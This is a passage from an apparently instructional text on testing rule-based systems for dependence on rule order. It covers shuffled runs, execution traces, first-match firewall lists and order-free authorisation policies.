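Without the limit, only the account in the second row shows that order matters. The other three give the same results in all 18 runs, so a test without that account would have missed the effect. The third account's rate does not depend on the order of the rules, but stopping early leaves it at 1.5% instead of 2%, which is why it is worth changing the limit separately.

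Larger rule bases have too many possible orders to test them all. Ten rules can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a tester would use a random sample. Even ten random shuffles will very likely include both orders of any two given rules, since the chance that the pair stays in the same order every time is only 1 in 512. But if a fault appears only when five rules run in one exact sequence, ten shuffles have about an 8% chance of producing it.

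The choice of cases is often the weaker part of the test, because shuffling the rules can't reveal a dependence on order if the rules involved never apply to the same case. The static checkers can help, because each warning from the pairwise test names two rules, and a tester can construct a case that satisfies both. The warning about bad-account and raise-rate leads to the first account in the table, and the one about raise-rate and SF-bonus leads to the second.

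If two runs with the same rules and facts give different results, and nothing else changed between them, this proves that control affects the answer. The difference may be unimportant, such as two lists with the same items in a different order. Matching results are weaker evidence because they cover only the cases and variations tested, and they do not show that the shared answer is right. PPS, the production system without conflict resolution, wrongly ships the warehouse's goods every time, so shuffling the rules would never reveal the mistake.

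The comparison also has to include the program's effects on the outside world, because two runs of the repaired warehouse rules can end with the same memory even though only one of them sent a lorry.

### What an execution trace adds

Once two runs disagree, their traces help to locate the cause. The tester can go down both lists of rule firings to the first step at which they differ, and see which rules were competing. For the 6,000 account at 1.5%, the traces differ at once:

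| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | raise-rate: 1.5% to 2% | SF-bonus: 1.5% to 2.5% |
| 2 | SF-bonus: 2% to 3% | none |

A trace can also show that a program reached the right answer for the wrong reason. A program might correctly refuse a loan to an applicant with a bad credit history, but only because a fact left over from the previous applicant happened to match a rule. The same fault could lead to a wrong decision for a later applicant.

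A single trace covers only one case under one setting. Someone who saw only the first run would find two sensible steps, each supported by an approved rule, and no sign that the customer might have received 2.5%. A trace that lists the whole conflict set also shows that SF-bonus could have run at the first step, but the reader would still need a second run, or a calculation by hand, to find out whether running it first would have changed the rate. Even that trace would not reveal pairs of rules that compete only over other accounts.

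### When the first matching rule wins

Order is easier to analyse in a simpler kind of rule list, common in firewalls, which control traffic between computer networks. A firewall compares each request with its rules from the top of the list and applies the first one that matches. The rules never change the request or add facts, so applying one rule cannot trigger another.

Suppose an office has these rules:

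1. Block all requests from the guest network.
2. Allow requests from anyone to the printer.
3. Allow requests from the guest network to the company's public website.

A guest who tries to print is blocked because rule 1 comes first. Swapping rules 1 and 2 would let guests print. Rule 3 never has any effect, since rule 1 catches every request that rule 3 would match. An administrator reading rule 3 on its own would reasonably conclude that guests can reach the website.

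Swapping two neighbouring rules in such a list changes a decision if and only if the rules give different decisions and some request matches both but no earlier rule. The order of rules 2 and 3 does not matter, because both allow the requests they match, and they overlap only if the printer and the website are on the same machine. Rules 1 and 2 give different decisions for guests who want to print, so their order matters. A checker can calculate these overlaps from the addresses in the rules, but it cannot determine which order the office wanted, because "guests may not use the printer" and "guests may use only the printer" are both reasonable policies.

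Designers can also remove order from the decision altogether. In an authorisation language, which specifies who may do what, they can have the interpreter check every rule and combine the results as follows:

- If any matching rule forbids the request, refuse it.
- Otherwise, if any matching rule permits the request, allow it.
- If no rule matches, refuse it.

The result is the same in any order, because the interpreter only checks whether a matching rule of each kind exists. Under this policy, guests cannot print or visit the website, whatever the order of the three rules. Adding a permission never blocks a request that was already allowed, nor does adding a prohibition allow one that was refused.

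Letting prohibitions override permissions makes an audit of the assertions much more reliable. An auditor who approves "forbid guests from using the payroll system" knows that no other rule can override it. A prohibition elsewhere may cancel a permission, but the auditor needs to search only the prohibitions for such exceptions.

However, the order-free method makes exceptions longer to write. In a first-match list, the office can let guests print by putting one permission above the general block. With the order-free method, the block would still override that permission, so the policy's author has to rewrite the block as "forbid guests from using anything except the printer". If the office later wants guests to use the website too, the author has to edit the prohibition again. An exception to an exception, such as a printer that guests may use except at weekends, makes the condition longer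 still. The leap-year rules were safe to reorder because their exclusions were written out in the same way.

The method also works only because the rules answer a single question about a single request, and none of them can add a fact that another rule tests. Giving prohibitions precedence would not be enough to provide the same guarantee for MYCIN or XCON, because rules in those systems add facts that later rules test.
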